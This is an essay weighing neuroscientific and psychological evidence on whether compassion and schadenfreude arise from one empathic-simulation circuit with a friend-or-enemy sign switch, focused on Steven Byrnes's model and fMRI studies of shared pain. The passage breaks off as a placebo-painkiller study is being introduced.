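# Whether compassion and schadenfreude come from one process of simulating another's feelings

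## The question and the possible answers

Compassion is concern for another's suffering and a wish for it to end. Schadenfreude is pleasure at another's misfortune. One person can feel both about the same kind of event, and psychologists and neuroscientists have not settled whether a single process in the brain produces them.

A basketball fan watches a player on her own team land badly, grimace, grab his knee and limp off the court. She winces and hopes he isn't injured. Later, the same thing happens to an opposing player, and she feels pleased, and perhaps a little ashamed of it. This is an ordinary reaction. In *Pleasure in response to out-group pain as a motivator of intergroup aggression*, Mina Cikara (2018) describes a study in which college basketball fans who identified more strongly with their team felt more schadenfreude at a rival player's injury.

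The two injuries look alike and presumably hurt about the same. But the opponent's injury also improves her team's chances, so her pleasure could come from his pain or from the likely win. Much of the dispute depends on distinguishing these two sources.

### The terms

Writers use the word "empathy" both for feeling what another person feels and for caring about that person, which causes confusion. The neuroscientist Tania Singer (2025), in *A neuroscience perspective on the plasticity of the social and relational brain*, separates the two. In the definition she uses, a person empathizes when observing or imagining someone else's feeling produces a similar emotional state in them, and they know that the other person is its source. Without that knowledge, the state is only emotional contagion. *What is Sympathy?* gives the example of someone who arrives at a lively party and becomes cheerful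 without noticing why. Singer describes compassion as feeling *for* someone rather than feeling *with* them. Klimecki (2015) makes the same distinction, treating empathy with suffering as sharing it and compassion as concern that does not require sharing it.

Feeling with someone and caring about them can each occur without the other. The fan might find her teammate's pain so upsetting that she looks away and thinks about something else. Singer calls this empathic distress and notes that it often leads people to withdraw. People can also feel concern about far more suffering than they could share. *The Moral Importance of Reflective Empathy* reports the psychologist Paul Bloom's observation that it is natural to speak of concern for millions of malaria victims but odd to speak of empathy for them. Any theory that derives compassion from shared feeling therefore needs to explain how one leads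 to the other.

It also matters how much of another's feeling a theory requires the observer to share. A woman who sees a man hit his thumb with a hammer does not feel a pain in her own thumb. *The Moral Importance of Reflective Empathy* says that she imagines such a pain more or less vividly. "Empathic simulation" is a useful term here because it means representing another's feeling with some of the same processes that represent one's own, whether or not this produces a noticeable feeling.

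Counter-empathy is pleasure at another person's apparent displeasure, or displeasure at their apparent pleasure. Schadenfreude is the best-known form. Its counterpart is displeasure at another's good fortune, which psychologists call "gluckschmerz". Envy is narrower, since it is displeasure at someone else's having an advantage that one lacks. Siamro and Jordan (2025), in *Disentangling Counter‐Empathy*, point out that low scores on empathy questionnaires seem to reflect indifference, not counter-empathy. A fan with no empathy for the opposing player would be indifferent to his injury. Cikara makes the same distinction and adds that indifference may lead to neglect but should not lead to active harm. An explanation of the fan's schadenfreude therefore has to account for his pleasure as well as his lack of compassion.

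Siamro and Jordan go further and define counter-empathy as a response to the other person's emotional state. Applied to schadenfreude, that definition assumes something that is in dispute, since the fan may be responding to the event (a good player is out of the game) without thinking about the player's feelings. The looser definition, which mentions only that the two people's feelings have opposite signs, doesn't make this assumption.

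"Gloating" is the nearest English word to schadenfreude. In *Parsing (malicious) pleasures*, Leach, Spears and Manstead (2015) propose using "gloating" only for the pleasure of defeating someone and "schadenfreude" only for the pleasure of watching a misfortune one did not cause. When they asked students to recall episodes fitting each description, the gloating episodes involved more direct competition. The distinction is real, but they acknowledge that psychologists have mostly used "schadenfreude" for any pleasure at any adversity. Both pleasures raise the question of a common mechanism, so the two words can serve as synonyms here.

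Spite also differs from schadenfreude, because it is a motive to make another person worse off, even when doing so also harms oneself. A fan who enjoys an opposing player's injury may be horrified at the thought of causing one.

Finally, a reward is an internal signal that makes whatever preceded it more attractive if the signal is positive, or less attractive if it is negative, in which case it is a punishment. Steven Byrnes, a researcher at the Astera Institute, stresses in *Social drives 1* (2025) that rewards in this sense are not things in the world. When a hungry mouse eats cheese, the reward is the signal this causes in its brain, not the cheese.

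### What "one mechanism" could mean

The hypothesis is that the brain simulates another person's feeling, and that whether it treats that person as a friend or an enemy determines whether the simulated feeling acts as a reward or a punishment. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2024; third preprint version, May 2026) states it most explicitly, as a proposed circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem. "Sharing a mechanism" can mean at least three things, so before weighing the hypothesis we have to ask what compassion and schadenfreude would have in common if it were true.

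Compassion and schadenfreude might share an input, with both starting from the same representation of the injured player's feeling. This is almost obvious in a weak sense, since the fan must somehow register that the player is in pain to be pleased about it. The hypothesis needs the stronger claim that both reactions start from a simulation, because she could instead register his pain as a plain fact. Preckel and Kanske (2018) describe the ability to infer what others think and feel as one that yields abstract, propositional knowledge, and Singer reviews evidence that this ability and empathy rely on different brain networks. She notes that people with psychopathy infer mental states normally but are less inclined to empathize.

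Compassion and schadenfreude might also share a computation and differ only in its sign. Suppose an injured player's feeling has a value of −4. The fan's brain multiplies it by +1 if the player is on her team, which gives her a punishment of −4, and by −1 if he is an opponent, which gives her a reward of +4. By the same rule, an opponent's joy at a winning basket hurts her and the joy of a player on her team pleases her. The idea is attractive because one multiplication would explain all four reactions. People do show all four. Cikara et al. (2014) define "intergroup empathy bias" as the tendency to empathize less with members of other groups and also to feel pleasure at their pain and pain at their pleasure. This pattern is weak evidence for the multiplication, however, because an opponent's joy in a contest usually comes with a loss for the fan, and the loss alone would be enough to upset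 her.

Compassion and schadenfreude might instead share only an output, the brain's general reward circuitry. There is good evidence that both engage this circuitry, but that proves very little about whether they come from one process. Cikara reports that the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain that helps animals and people learn which actions bring rewards, became active in baseball fans when a rival team failed. Singer reports increased activity in the same region, and in the medial orbitofrontal cortex behind the forehead, when people trained in compassion watched videos of others suffering. But food and money also engage the reward circuitry. In *Neural bases of ingroup altruistic motivation in soccer fans*, fans squeezed a handgrip to earn money for themselves, for fellow fans or for people who were not fans, and value signals in the medial orbitofrontal cortex overlapped across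 all three cases.

The overlap counts slightly against the hypothesis. If compassion and schadenfreude differ by a change of sign, seeing someone suffer should be unpleasant for the compassionate observer and rewarding for the gloating one. Preckel and Kanske instead link compassion to activity in reward regions and to positive feeling towards the person who suffers. That feeling may be warmth or affection, which an observer can have while being pained by the suffering. Still, the shared output does not support a sign change, so evidence for the hypothesis has to come from the input and the computation.

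### Four candidate accounts

A simple formula helps to separate the rival explanations. Let *f* be the other person's feeling as the observer simulates it, negative for pain. Let *w* be the weight that this simulation carries, and let *b* be whatever else the event is worth to the observer, such as a better chance of winning. Then:

reward = *w* × *f* + *b*

Everyone can agree that *w* is positive for a teammate, so that his pain acts as a punishment for her. The disagreement is about what happens with an opponent.

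On the sign-reversal account, *w* becomes negative. The fan still simulates the player's pain, but the simulation itself pleases her. On the account of suppression plus separate reward, *w* shrinks towards zero and the pleasure comes from *b*. On the account of competing responses, *w* stays positive, *b* is also positive, and what she feels depends on which term is larger. OUPblog, the blog of Oxford University Press, describes a case in roughly these terms, in which a rude and abusive boss stumbles in front of a crowd and an employee's satisfaction overrides his concern. On the account of appraisal without simulation, the fan's pleasure comes entirely from *b*. She is pleased because she judges the injury good for her side or thinks the player deserved it, and her pleasure needs no simulated pain.

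| Account | What happens when an opponent is hurt | A prediction that tells it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Sign reversal | The observer simulates his pain, and its effect on reward flips | The more of his pain she simulates, the more pleased she is; blocking the simulation removes the pleasure |
| Suppression plus separate reward | The simulation weakens, and pleasure comes from another source | Signs of shared pain fall below their level for a neutral stranger, and gloating depends on that fall |
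| Competing responses | Sympathy and pleasure both arise, and the stronger prevails | Both are detectable in one person at one event, and weakening either lets the other show |
| Appraisal without simulation | The observer judges the event good for herself or deserved | Pleasure follows the judged gain or desert, whatever happens to the simulation, even if the victim feels nothing |

Suppression and appraisal are the hardest pair to separate. Once *w* reaches zero, the formula is the same for both, and a judgement that the injury helps one's team is an obvious candidate for the "separate" reward. They differ over whether the loss of empathy helps explain gloating or only tends to accompany it. Different accounts may also be right about different cases, since the pleasure of seeing a rival team lose a star player need not work like the pleasure of seeing a bully slapped.

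### Reading feelings from brain activity

Much of the evidence on these predictions comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen that follow the activity of large populations of nerve cells by a few seconds. Researchers use it to see which brain regions are more active in one condition than in another. It does not measure feelings, and most regions take part in many mental processes. For example, pictures of fearful faces reliably activate the amygdala, but an active amygdala does not show that someone is afraid. *How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies*, a primer on a related method, explains that learning, surprise and attention activate it too.

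Neuroscientists call inferring a mental state from brain activity "reverse inference". It is a particular problem here because one of the usual markers of shared pain is activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. Researchers once treated activity there as a sign of mental conflict, but *When fixing problems kills personal development* recounts that others later found effort alone would produce it. *Data Triangulation in Consumer Neuroscience* adds that the area also responds to gaining and losing rewards. Activity there in a fan watching an opponent get hurt could therefore reflect shared pain, conflict, effort, or a response to a gain or loss.

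Such inferences are weak but have some value. Suppose that a region becomes active on nine out of ten occasions when people gloat, and on six out of ten similar occasions when they do not. An experimenter who initially put the probability of gloating at 50 per cent should raise it to 60 per cent on seeing the activity. A more selective region would justify a larger change, and so would a link to behaviour. Hein, Silani and colleagues (2010), in *Neural responses to ingroup and outgroup members' suffering predict individual differences*, found that activity in the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, predicted which soccer fans would not help a rival fan in pain. That is better evidence of an antagonistic response than the activity alone, but it does not show whether the fans had first simulated the rival's pain.

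### The claim about copying

The single-process hypothesis would need a further argument to support the stronger claim that nobody could copy human compassion into another kind of mind without also copying the capacity to gloat. Even if sign reversal is exactly right about humans, a designer could apparently keep *w* above zero for everyone, and the resulting mind would be pained by suffering and never pleased by it. Showing that this is impossible would require finding something that stops *w* from staying positive, or some part of compassion that fails unless *w* can be negative. The question matters in practice to Byrnes, who studies social instincts partly because people who build brain-like AI will want it to care about human welfare.

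Refuting the hypothesis would not make copying safe either. If gloating comes from judging that a rival's loss is one's own gain, a mind without a friend-or-enemy switch could still come to welcome other people's misfortunes whenever it stood to gain from them.

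## One circuit with a friend-or-enemy switch

Byrnes divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. It starts with random settings and builds up a person's knowledge from experience. The Steering Subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem, and genes specify what its circuits do. It makes people recoil from spiders, and it sends the reward signals that make pain bad and food good to someone hungry. Byrnes thinks compassion and gloating also start from reward signals, so some circuit in the Steering Subsystem must respond to other people's feelings.

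### How an innate circuit could recognise sadness

That is hard because everything a woman knows about her friend, including that he is sad, is in the Learning Subsystem. She learned this during her life, so her genes can't have specified which cells would represent it. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes describes such knowledge as an enormous set of unlabelled entries, in which, for example, pattern 387294 makes pattern 579823 more likely. Activity from these entries reaches the Steering Subsystem without any label showing what it represents. Byrnes calls this the symbol grounding problem.

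An entry's location in the cortex helps a little, since some regions deal with sound and others with sight, but not enough. You may react quite differently if Jun tells you that Xiu finds you cute than if he tells you that Fang does, even though the two messages consist of much the same kinds of data.

A genetically specified detector for sad faces or crying would not fully solve the problem, because it could not explain why a text message about the death of a friend's father is upsetting. For that, the innate circuit needs some access to what the recipient understands. A reader suggested to Byrnes that people respond innately to "microexpressions", which cross a face too briefly for most observers to notice. Byrnes doubted this because blind people seem to have normal social intuitions, and because the things that do trigger innate reactions, such as big spiders and sudden noises, are very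 easy to notice. His reasons don't exclude an innate response to crying, which is hard to miss and which blind people can hear.

### Reading another person's feeling

Byrnes's solution starts with crude innate detectors for other people, which respond to things like faces, voices and a human gait. He is confident that they exist because nearly all animals treat members of their own species differently from everything else, for instance when they mate or fight. He thinks the visual detectors are in or near the superior colliculus, a brainstem area that processes sight. When any detector responds, it turns on a signal he originally called the "thinking of a conspecific" flag (a conspecific is a member of the same species). In April 2026 he renamed it the "social attention reflex" to emphasize its similarity to other fast, involuntary reactions such as a startle.

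People also react to friends who are not in the room. Byrnes explains this with "short-term predictors", small learning circuits that each use activity from the Learning Subsystem to predict an innate signal. When the signal arrives, the predictor adjusts itself to reduce its error. After some encounters with spiders, a predictor will associate the word "spider" with the jolt of arousal that spiders cause, and then hearing that there is one behind you is enough to cause the jolt. In the same way, a predictor can turn on the social attention reflex when someone thinks of a friend.

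*Social drives 1* explains that if only the sight of a spider were punishing, people would learn to avoid the punishment by closing their eyes. A predictor that acts before the reward signal prevents this, because believing that a spider is nearby then produces a real punishment. In the same way, believing that a friend is suffering can hurt even when the friend is far away.

So far the circuit detects that the observer is thinking of someone else, but not how that person feels. To detect the feeling, Byrnes uses a predictor that learns from the observer's own feelings. The cortex receives signals about the state of the body (interoception), in which he includes pain and temperature, and sorts them into concepts, such as pain. The predictor learns which of these concepts accompany an innate signal of displeasure. This is easy to learn, because when a person is in pain and paying attention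 to it, the concept and the signal are active together. The May 2026 revision of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* calls such a predictor an "interoceptive concept finder". Byrnes compares it to a linear probe, a simple classifier that AI researchers train to find where a neural network represents something.

Someone else's feelings can activate a concept that a person learned from her own. Byrnes uses smiling to explain this. People notice that they smile when they are pleased, so they come to associate smiles with pleasure. Seeing another person smile then weakly activates the concept of pleasure, which activates the predictor. He points out that "I am juggling" and "you are juggling" are different thoughts but share the concept of juggling. Likewise, the sight of a player clutching his knee could activate the concept of pain in a basketball fan who has hurt her own knee.

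This link would fade if the predictor were always learning. Suppose that the fan watches the injured player and her predictor gives −0.6, but her own displeasure is zero. If the predictor removed a tenth of this error each time, its output would shrink to about −0.07 after twenty such occasions, and she would soon feel almost nothing about other people's injuries. Byrnes therefore proposes that the predictor learns only while a person is attending to her own bodily sensations. His example is a novel with an enraged hero. The reader may feel mild anger on the hero's behalf, or none, so the concept of rage no longer matches her bodily state. He thinks the predictor still gives an output at such times but doesn't adjust.

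The fan's own sensations would also interfere, because they normally determine which feeling-concepts are active. If she is comfortable in her seat, the concept of pain should stay inactive. Byrnes proposes that the social attention reflex withdraws attention from her body for a fraction of a second. Her sensations then no longer constrain the feeling-concepts, which settle into whatever best fits what she is seeing and thinking about, in this case the injured player. The concept of pain becomes active, and the predictor responds much as it would to her own pain. The reflex also opens a gate that is otherwise shut, letting the predictor's output through as a signal that someone else seems to be displeased.

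The older version of the post illustrates the difference between one's own feelings and the other's with a tyrannical boss, Zoe. One of her employees feels stressed whenever she approaches, whatever her mood. A predictor that learns from sights and sounds will pick up that pattern. The predictor that learns from his bodily feelings will not, but it will respond if Zoe herself seems stressed. The Steering Subsystem can thus receive both pieces of information without confusing them. The example concerns arousal, and Byrnes says the same logic applies to happiness, anger and pain. Compassion and gloating depend on whether the other person seems to feel pleasure or displeasure.

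Byrnes concludes from this arrangement that social instincts can respond directly only to what other people seem to feel. The employee can imagine that Zoe is looking at a saxophone, but the Steering Subsystem has no innate signal for saxophones or for league standings. The fan may be pleased that a rival's injury improves her team's chances, but on this account that pleasure would have to come from some other mechanism.

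### The sign and size of the reaction

In Byrnes's account, a "friend (+) vs enemy (–) parameter" determines whether another person's pleasure is good or bad news. A mildly negative value goes with hatred, and an extremely negative one with an urge to attack immediately. Byrnes expects two groups of neurons to carry the value, one for "friend" and one for "enemy", with each inhibiting the other, as he thinks happens with hunger and fullness in the hypothalamus. He guesses that both groups are somewhere in the medial hypothalamus, but he leaves most of the question of how the brain sets the value open.

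Byrnes feels warmly towards both his neighbour and his boss, but he reacts more strongly to his boss's apparent feelings because more depends on them. To account for this difference, he adds arousal to the circuit. When an observer notices and recognises someone, her arousal jumps for a fraction of a second. The size of the jump reflects how important the encounter seems to her, and it scales her reaction up or down. This arousal is her own, not a simulation of the other person's.

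Byrnes describes the circuit in words and diagrams. A convenient shorthand for his account, though not one he uses, is:

r = *a* × *f* × *p*

Here *r* is the reward, *a* is arousal, *f* is the friend-enemy value and *p* is the pleasure the other person seems to feel, negative for displeasure. (The earlier formula used *f* for the other's simulated feeling, which is now *p*, and the weight *w* is now *a* × *f*.) Arousal runs from 0 to 1, and *f* and *p* run from −1 to +1. Suppose the fan is moderately aroused, with *a* = 0.5, and an injured player seems to be in considerable pain, with *p* = −0.6. If he plays for her team and *f* = +0.8, the reward is 0.5 × 0.8 × (−0.6) = −0.24, which is a punishment. If he is an opponent and *f* = −0.8, the reward is 0.5 × (−0.8) × (−0.6) = +0.24.

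The formula has no term for how much the injury helps her team. Byrnes's account allows that a better chance of winning would also please her, since the brain has many other sources of reward, but he claims that the opponent's pain would please her even if nothing else about the injury did. Her pleasure would be proportional to how bad the pain seemed, so an opponent who looked half as hurt would give her a reward of +0.12, and one who jumped up smiling would give her a small punishment.

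Under the formula, a stranger's pain would have no effect on the observer if the stranger's friend-enemy value were zero. But people often wince at a stranger's accident, so either the value for strangers would usually have to be somewhat positive, or some other process would have to cause the wince.

Byrnes also doubts that arousal only multiplies. He thinks very high arousal can overwhelm people and be unpleasant in itself. If the opponent's leg breaks horribly, with *a* = 1 and *p* = −0.9, the product is +0.72. But if being overwhelmed subtracts 0.8, the fan ends up at −0.08 and looks away in horror. In this version, her horror needn't involve compassion. This change makes the model more realistic but harder to refute, because distress at a rival's injury no longer shows that the sign failed to flip.

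### Four rewards from one circuit

Byrnes developed the proposal in November 2025, in *Social drives 1*, by sorting the rewards that the circuit produces. He asks whether the observer regards the other person as a friend or an enemy, and whether that person is thinking about the observer at the time. The answers give four kinds of reward:

| | The other person is not thinking about the observer | The other person is thinking about the observer |
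|---|---|---|
| **Friend** | Sympathy Reward: wanting friends to be happy and not to suffer | Approval Reward: wanting friends to like and admire one, and to give credit and not blame |
| **Enemy** | Schadenfreude Reward: wanting enemies to suffer and not to be happy | Provocation Reward: wanting to pick fights with enemies |

These are names for groups of situations in which the circuit produces a reward, and Byrnes doesn't propose a separate mechanism for each. The right-hand column depends on timing. When someone turns round, makes eye contact or says "hey", the detectors for other people respond strongly, so the circuit is especially active. The other person is probably also thinking about the observer at that moment, so if he looks pleased, he is probably pleased with her. Over the years she learns to want that. With an enemy, presumably, she learns to enjoy his annoyance at her, and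 so to provoke him.

Learning also connects schadenfreude with spite. For Byrnes, a desire is an idea that has become attractive because it was active just before a reward. If the fan feels a reward whenever she thinks of an enemy in pain, the thought of causing the pain should become attractive too. He therefore says that the enemy setting leads to both spite and schadenfreude. People who gloat over an injury they would never inflict must then have a stronger motive against inflicting it, and Approval Reward is an obvious candidate.

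Byrnes has the impression that strong sympathy and a strong wish for approval don't go together, though we might expect them to if one circuit produces both. He explains this with an imaginary woman called Phoebe, who barely reacts to people at the edge of her vision or to voices across a room, but reacts reliably to eye contact and to people who want her attention. Her circuit is therefore active mostly when others are thinking about her, and she grows up caring more about admiration than about other people's welfare.

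The explanation is plausible. But if a difference in what people notice can make two traits from one circuit unrelated, then finding that two traits are unrelated would not show that they have different sources. Someone could use the same argument to defend the link between compassion and gloating against unfavourable evidence.

The enemy row is also much less developed than the friend row. Byrnes works out the consequences of Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward at length but sets the other two aside because he considers them less important for AI alignment, the problem of giving AI systems acceptable goals. He describes Schadenfreude Reward in little more than a sentence.

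### From a punishment to compassion

On the friend side, a punishment of −0.24 isn't yet concern for anyone, because the fan could end it by looking away as well as by helping her teammate. Byrnes accepts this and lists five ways sympathy can fail to arise, most of which correspond to parts of the formula. A person may not be thinking about the sufferer, or may think of him as something like an automaton, in which case the social attention reflex doesn't occur. She may see him as an enemy, which changes the sign of *f*, or as unimportant, which lowers *a*. Or she may believe that he is doing fine, which changes *p*. Because sympathy is unpleasant, people have a motive to bring about each of these.

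Byrnes finds it puzzling that people keep paying attention to a suffering friend. He attributes this partly to Approval Reward, which makes it pleasant to imagine being an obviously compassionate person whom others would admire. Anxiety also keeps people's attention on unpleasant things, whether they like it or not. He adds that other social drives may contribute, including love and a general drive to think about and spend time with other people.

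Without these additions, the friend setting seems to produce something closer to what Singer calls empathic distress than to compassion. Byrnes also needs Approval Reward to explain why people who have relieved someone's suffering tend to feel better than normal afterward, since Sympathy Reward would only return them to normal. On his account, Approval Reward comes from the same circuit, but love and anxiety do not. So at least some of what turns shared displeasure into concern may lie outside the process that compassion is supposed to share with schadenfreude.

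Gloating seems to need less help, because if an enemy's suffering is rewarding, each thought of it encourages another and the observer has nothing to escape from. Flipping the sign from pain to pleasure therefore also changes whether the observer has a reason to keep looking. A fan should tend to watch the replay of a rival's fall and avoid the replay when the player who falls is on her own team, unless worry or affection keeps her watching.

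### Byrnes's doubts about his own model

Byrnes is less confident in the later parts of his argument. He describes the division of the brain, the innate detectors and the short-term predictors as "rock-solid" in his mind. He feels "pretty good" about the method for reading out another's feelings, which was newer. The social instincts he builds from these parts, including the compassion / spite circuit, are, he says, "much more new and speculative, and are oversimplified at best". The change of sign, which distinguishes his account of gloating from its rivals, belongs to this last group.

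He has also revised the model repeatedly. An earlier post, *Spatial attention as a “tell” for empathetic simulation?*, looked for a sign of simulation in spatial attention, the location a person is attending to. He now calls that post wrong. He once thought people crave the approval of those they admire, but now thinks they crave it from anyone with whom an encounter feels important. In May 2026 he rewrote the explanation of how attention and learning interact, partly to remove errors.

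Byrnes's corrections to his theory don't count against the current version. But he tests his ideas largely against everyday experience, which was evidently compatible with more than one of them. Everyday experience is a particularly poor guide to whether attention withdraws from the body. Byrnes argues that people routinely fail to notice gaps in attention that last a fraction of a second, as when they miss an obvious change in a scene. If he is right, people could also fail to notice their attention leaving their bodies, so introspection can neither refute nor confirm that it does.

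Byrnes says that even "transient empathetic simulation" may be an overstatement, because the circuit needs only a learned association between what the observer sees and some concept of a feeling. An employee who notices that Zoe is stressed doesn't have to take her perspective or feel anything like her stress. The process still counts as empathic simulation, since the predictor learned from the observer's own displeasure. But it is simulation only in a weak sense, which brings the sign-reversal account close to the view that gloating follows from appraisal alone.

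Byrnes also concedes that there could equally well be "two or three or seven" circuits, although he finds it elegant that one might explain so much social behaviour. Suppose there were two, one active for friends and the other for enemies, and both received the same signal about the other person's feelings. Compassion and gloating would then share only that input. The fan would behave just as the formula predicts, although no part of her brain would be flipping a sign. Byrnes's own guess that "friend" and "enemy" are separate groups of neurons already partly fits this picture.

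### Whether experiments could test the circuit

In the comments on *Social drives 1*, a reader raised several cases in which people's feelings don't seem to match the friend-or-enemy switch. Someone may envy a friend who wins an award, or admire a competitor they dislike, and people sometimes feel compassion for an injured enemy. For the last case, the reader cited a survey in Afghanistan in which 65 per cent of respondents said they would save the life of a surrendering enemy combatant who had killed someone close to them, and 31 per cent said they would not. The survey is weaker evidence of compassion than it looks, because respondents reported only what they would do, and a person can spare an enemy out of duty without feeling compassion.

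Byrnes replied that envy isn't a social instinct. If Sally has a juice box and you have none, her juice reminds you of the juice you want, and you feel the same frustration as if the juice were missing from your lunch. In the earlier formula, he assigns envy to *b*. Envy becomes social only afterwards, when the unpleasant feeling makes you see Sally as more of an enemy.

For the other two cases, Byrnes proposed that the friend-enemy value depends on which aspect of a person one is attending to. Someone who says that Genghis Khan killed a catastrophic number of people but was a talented leader sees him as an enemy in the first half of the sentence and a friend in the second. Byrnes suggested that the value can flip within a second or two, but that people don't feel admiration and schadenfreude towards the same person at the same instant. On this account, a soldier who feels compassion for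 a wounded enemy momentarily sees him as a friend.

The reader was not entirely satisfied, and wrote that Byrnes seemed to be "adding more gears" as he went and that it was hard to tell whether his answers followed from one consistent model or were merely plausible. Byrnes said he knew the danger of making up explanations after the fact and thought he was fairly good at avoiding it, "although maybe everybody thinks that about themselves". He described much of his previous answer as low-confidence brainstorming.

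The reader also suggested a test. Experimenters can record the electrical activity of the cheek muscles, which are active in smiling, and the brow muscles, which are active in frowning. They could do this while prompting people to think alternately about what is admirable and what is blameworthy in the same person. If Byrnes is right, the two sets of muscles should alternate and seldom be active together.

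Byrnes doubted that this would settle anything. The participants might be thinking about something else, such as an embarrassing episode at school, and nobody knows how facial expressions correspond to his proposed internal variables. Even if a friendly and an angry expression appeared together, the two groups of neurons might have been active one after the other, too close in time to tell apart. He expected to be able to explain either result, as he did with a proposed study of stage fright. If nervous speakers looked at the audience's eyes more than others did, eye contact could be causing the fright, and if they looked less, they could be avoiding eye contact because they found it overwhelming.

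Byrnes was similarly cautious when a reader of the 2024 post argued that the link between others' feelings and one's own should fade in a person who saw no human face for months. He answered that his theory makes no firm prediction about this, because learned concepts might take much longer than that to drift.

His candour is welcome, but a model that can accommodate either result of an experiment gains no support from either. The rapid flipping is especially convenient because it lets the sign-reversal account explain mixed feelings, which would otherwise favour the account in which sympathy and pleasure compete. fMRI is so slow that a value flipping every second would be very hard to distinguish from two responses that occur together.

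Byrnes would trust anatomy more. He suggests finding the cells that detect faces, tracing where their connections go, and studying each destination as a candidate for the social attention reflex. He also hopes for a connectome, a complete map of a brain's connections, and thinks one for the mouse is feasible within years.

His main argument against psychological experiments is that an experiment needs two plausible hypotheses to choose between, and he usually struggles to find even one that fits everything known about the brain. That is a fair objection when the question is how a circuit in the hypothalamus works, but it applies less well to gloating. Psychologists have at least three other explanations for gloating, and they disagree with his about how the observer's pleasure should change when the victim's apparent pain changes but the observer's gain does not. An experimenter could establish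 beforehand whom the participants regard as an enemy, keep their attention on the same aspect of him, and vary only how much he seems to suffer. The result wouldn't show which neurons are involved, but if a gloater's pleasure stayed the same as the apparent suffering changed, that would be hard to reconcile with r = *a* × *f* × *p*.

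## Whether we use our own feelings to represent another's

In Byrnes's circuit, a predictor that learned from the observer's own displeasure also detects another person's. If people register others' pain in some entirely different way, this predictor can't supply the signal that compassion and schadenfreude are supposed to share. Most of the evidence concerns pain, because experimenters can give a volunteer a measured electric shock and then have her watch someone else apparently receive one.

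### Overlapping activity and a shared code

According to the "shared representations" account, we understand another person's feeling by using the same mental representations as when we have that feeling ourselves. The account grew out of brain scans showing that two regions become more active both when people are in pain and when they watch someone else in pain. These are the anterior insula, folded inside the side of the brain, and the midcingulate cortex, on its inner surface. *Shared and distinct functional networks for empathy and pain processing* (Fallon, Roberts and Stancak, 2020) pooled 39 studies of people observing pain, with 1,112 participants, and compared them with a large database of studies of felt pain. Activity overlapped in both regions and in some sensory and frontal areas. But felt pain was more likely to activate the posterior insula, which receives signals from the pain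 nerves, and observed pain was more likely to activate parts of the parietal, frontal and visual cortex.

Overlap between brain responses to one's own pain and to other people's is weak evidence that we use our own feelings to represent another's. Fallon and colleagues point out that the anterior insula and midcingulate, where the responses overlap, are among the most commonly active regions in all fMRI research. Each voxel, the smallest volume that fMRI measures, also covers thousands of neurons, so some neurons could respond to one's own pain while others in the same voxel respond to other people's.

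Researchers try to get round this by comparing patterns across many voxels. Suppose that four neighbouring voxels respond with strengths of 3, 1, 3 and 1 when a woman gets a shock, and with 1, 3, 1 and 3 when she watches a friend get one. The average is 2 both times, so a conventional analysis finds the same activity in the region even though the patterns are opposites. A better test is to train a classifier, a program that learns to tell patterns apart, on a person's own pain and see whether it recognises someone else's. If it does, the brain probably uses a shared code for both. Byrnes's predictor has to do much the same thing inside the brain.

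### What the patterns have in common

Krishnan, Woo and colleagues (2016), in *Somatic and vicarious pain are represented by dissociable multivariate brain patterns*, found no sign of a shared code. They applied heat of 46, 47 or 48°C to the forearms and feet of 28 people. On other trials they showed them pictures of injured hands and feet and asked them to imagine the injuries happening to their own bodies. They tracked felt pain using a brain-wide pattern that earlier studies had linked to it. This pattern was stronger for the hottest stimulus than for the mildest in every participant, but stronger for the worst injuries than for the mildest in only 9 people (32 per cent), which is no better than chance.

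They then trained a second pattern to track how much pain people reported when they looked at the pictures. It distinguished the worst injuries from the mildest in everyone, but high from low heat in only 64 per cent of people, not significantly better than chance. The two patterns were almost uncorrelated across the whole brain (−0.03) and negatively correlated in the anterior insula (−0.31) and a neighbouring part of the cingulate (−0.41), where average activity did overlap. The second pattern drew mainly on areas people use to consider what others think and want.

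These results are striking, especially because participants were told to imagine the injury on their own bodies, which should have encouraged shared representations. But training a pattern to predict heat pain favors whatever signals predict it best, and those probably include sensory signals that no picture could produce. Krishnan and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not be the most sensitive one for finding shared representations, and that looking for them would mean training one classifier on both kinds of pain together. So the pattern that best predicts one's own pain does not seem to be shared, but some weaker component still could be.

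*Cross-modal representations of first-hand and vicarious pain, disgust and fairness* (Corradi-Dell'Acqua, Tusche and colleagues, 2016) provides some evidence of such a component. The researchers gave 19 women painful shocks and disgusting tastes, matched for unpleasantness, and had each woman watch a friend receive the same. The women also responded to unfair offers in a game about dividing money. In the left anterior insula and the midcingulate, a classifier trained on a woman's own pain could also recognise her friend's pain, her own disgust, her friend's disgust and unfair offers. In the right anterior insula, classifiers could recognise the experience they were trained on but mostly could not recognise the others.

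The transfer was real but small. Corradi-Dell'Acqua and colleagues measured it with d′, an index that is zero for guessing, and most of the successful transfers scored around 0.2 or 0.3. A classifier with a d′ of 0.3 and no bias towards either answer is right about 56 per cent of the time.

The classifier also picked up disgust and unfairness, so what transferred wasn't specific to pain. This fits Byrnes's proposal well, because his circuit only needs to detect that a basketball player feels displeasure, not that the player's knee hurts. Krishnan's failure to find a shared code for pain is therefore weaker evidence against his proposal than against the idea that we literally feel other people's pain.

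The shared signal could be arousal, or a response to anything important, and the experiment did not include the exciting but pleasant events needed to rule this out. Arousal is neither positive nor negative, so if the signal were the same for a rival's agony and a rival's triumph, reversing it could not make the agony pleasant and the triumph unpleasant to an observer.

The brain may also represent observed pain in a way specific to pain. Krishnan's second pattern was unrelated to patterns that the same researchers had found for romantic rejection and for unpleasant pictures. *Empathic pain evoked by sensory and emotional-communicative cues* identified patterns common to two ways of showing someone in pain, and those patterns did not respond to upsetting images without pain in them. Rütgen and Lamm (2024), in *Dissecting shared pain representations to understand their behavioral and clinical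 relevance*, propose that people share pain at several levels, from features specific to pain to general ones such as negative feeling. This would fit most of these findings, though a theory with several levels is harder to refute than the original one.

### Dulling a person's own pain

Pattern studies are still correlational. If people use their own pain system to represent others' pain, interfering with that system should change how they respond to others. A group at the University of Vienna tested this with placebo painkillers.

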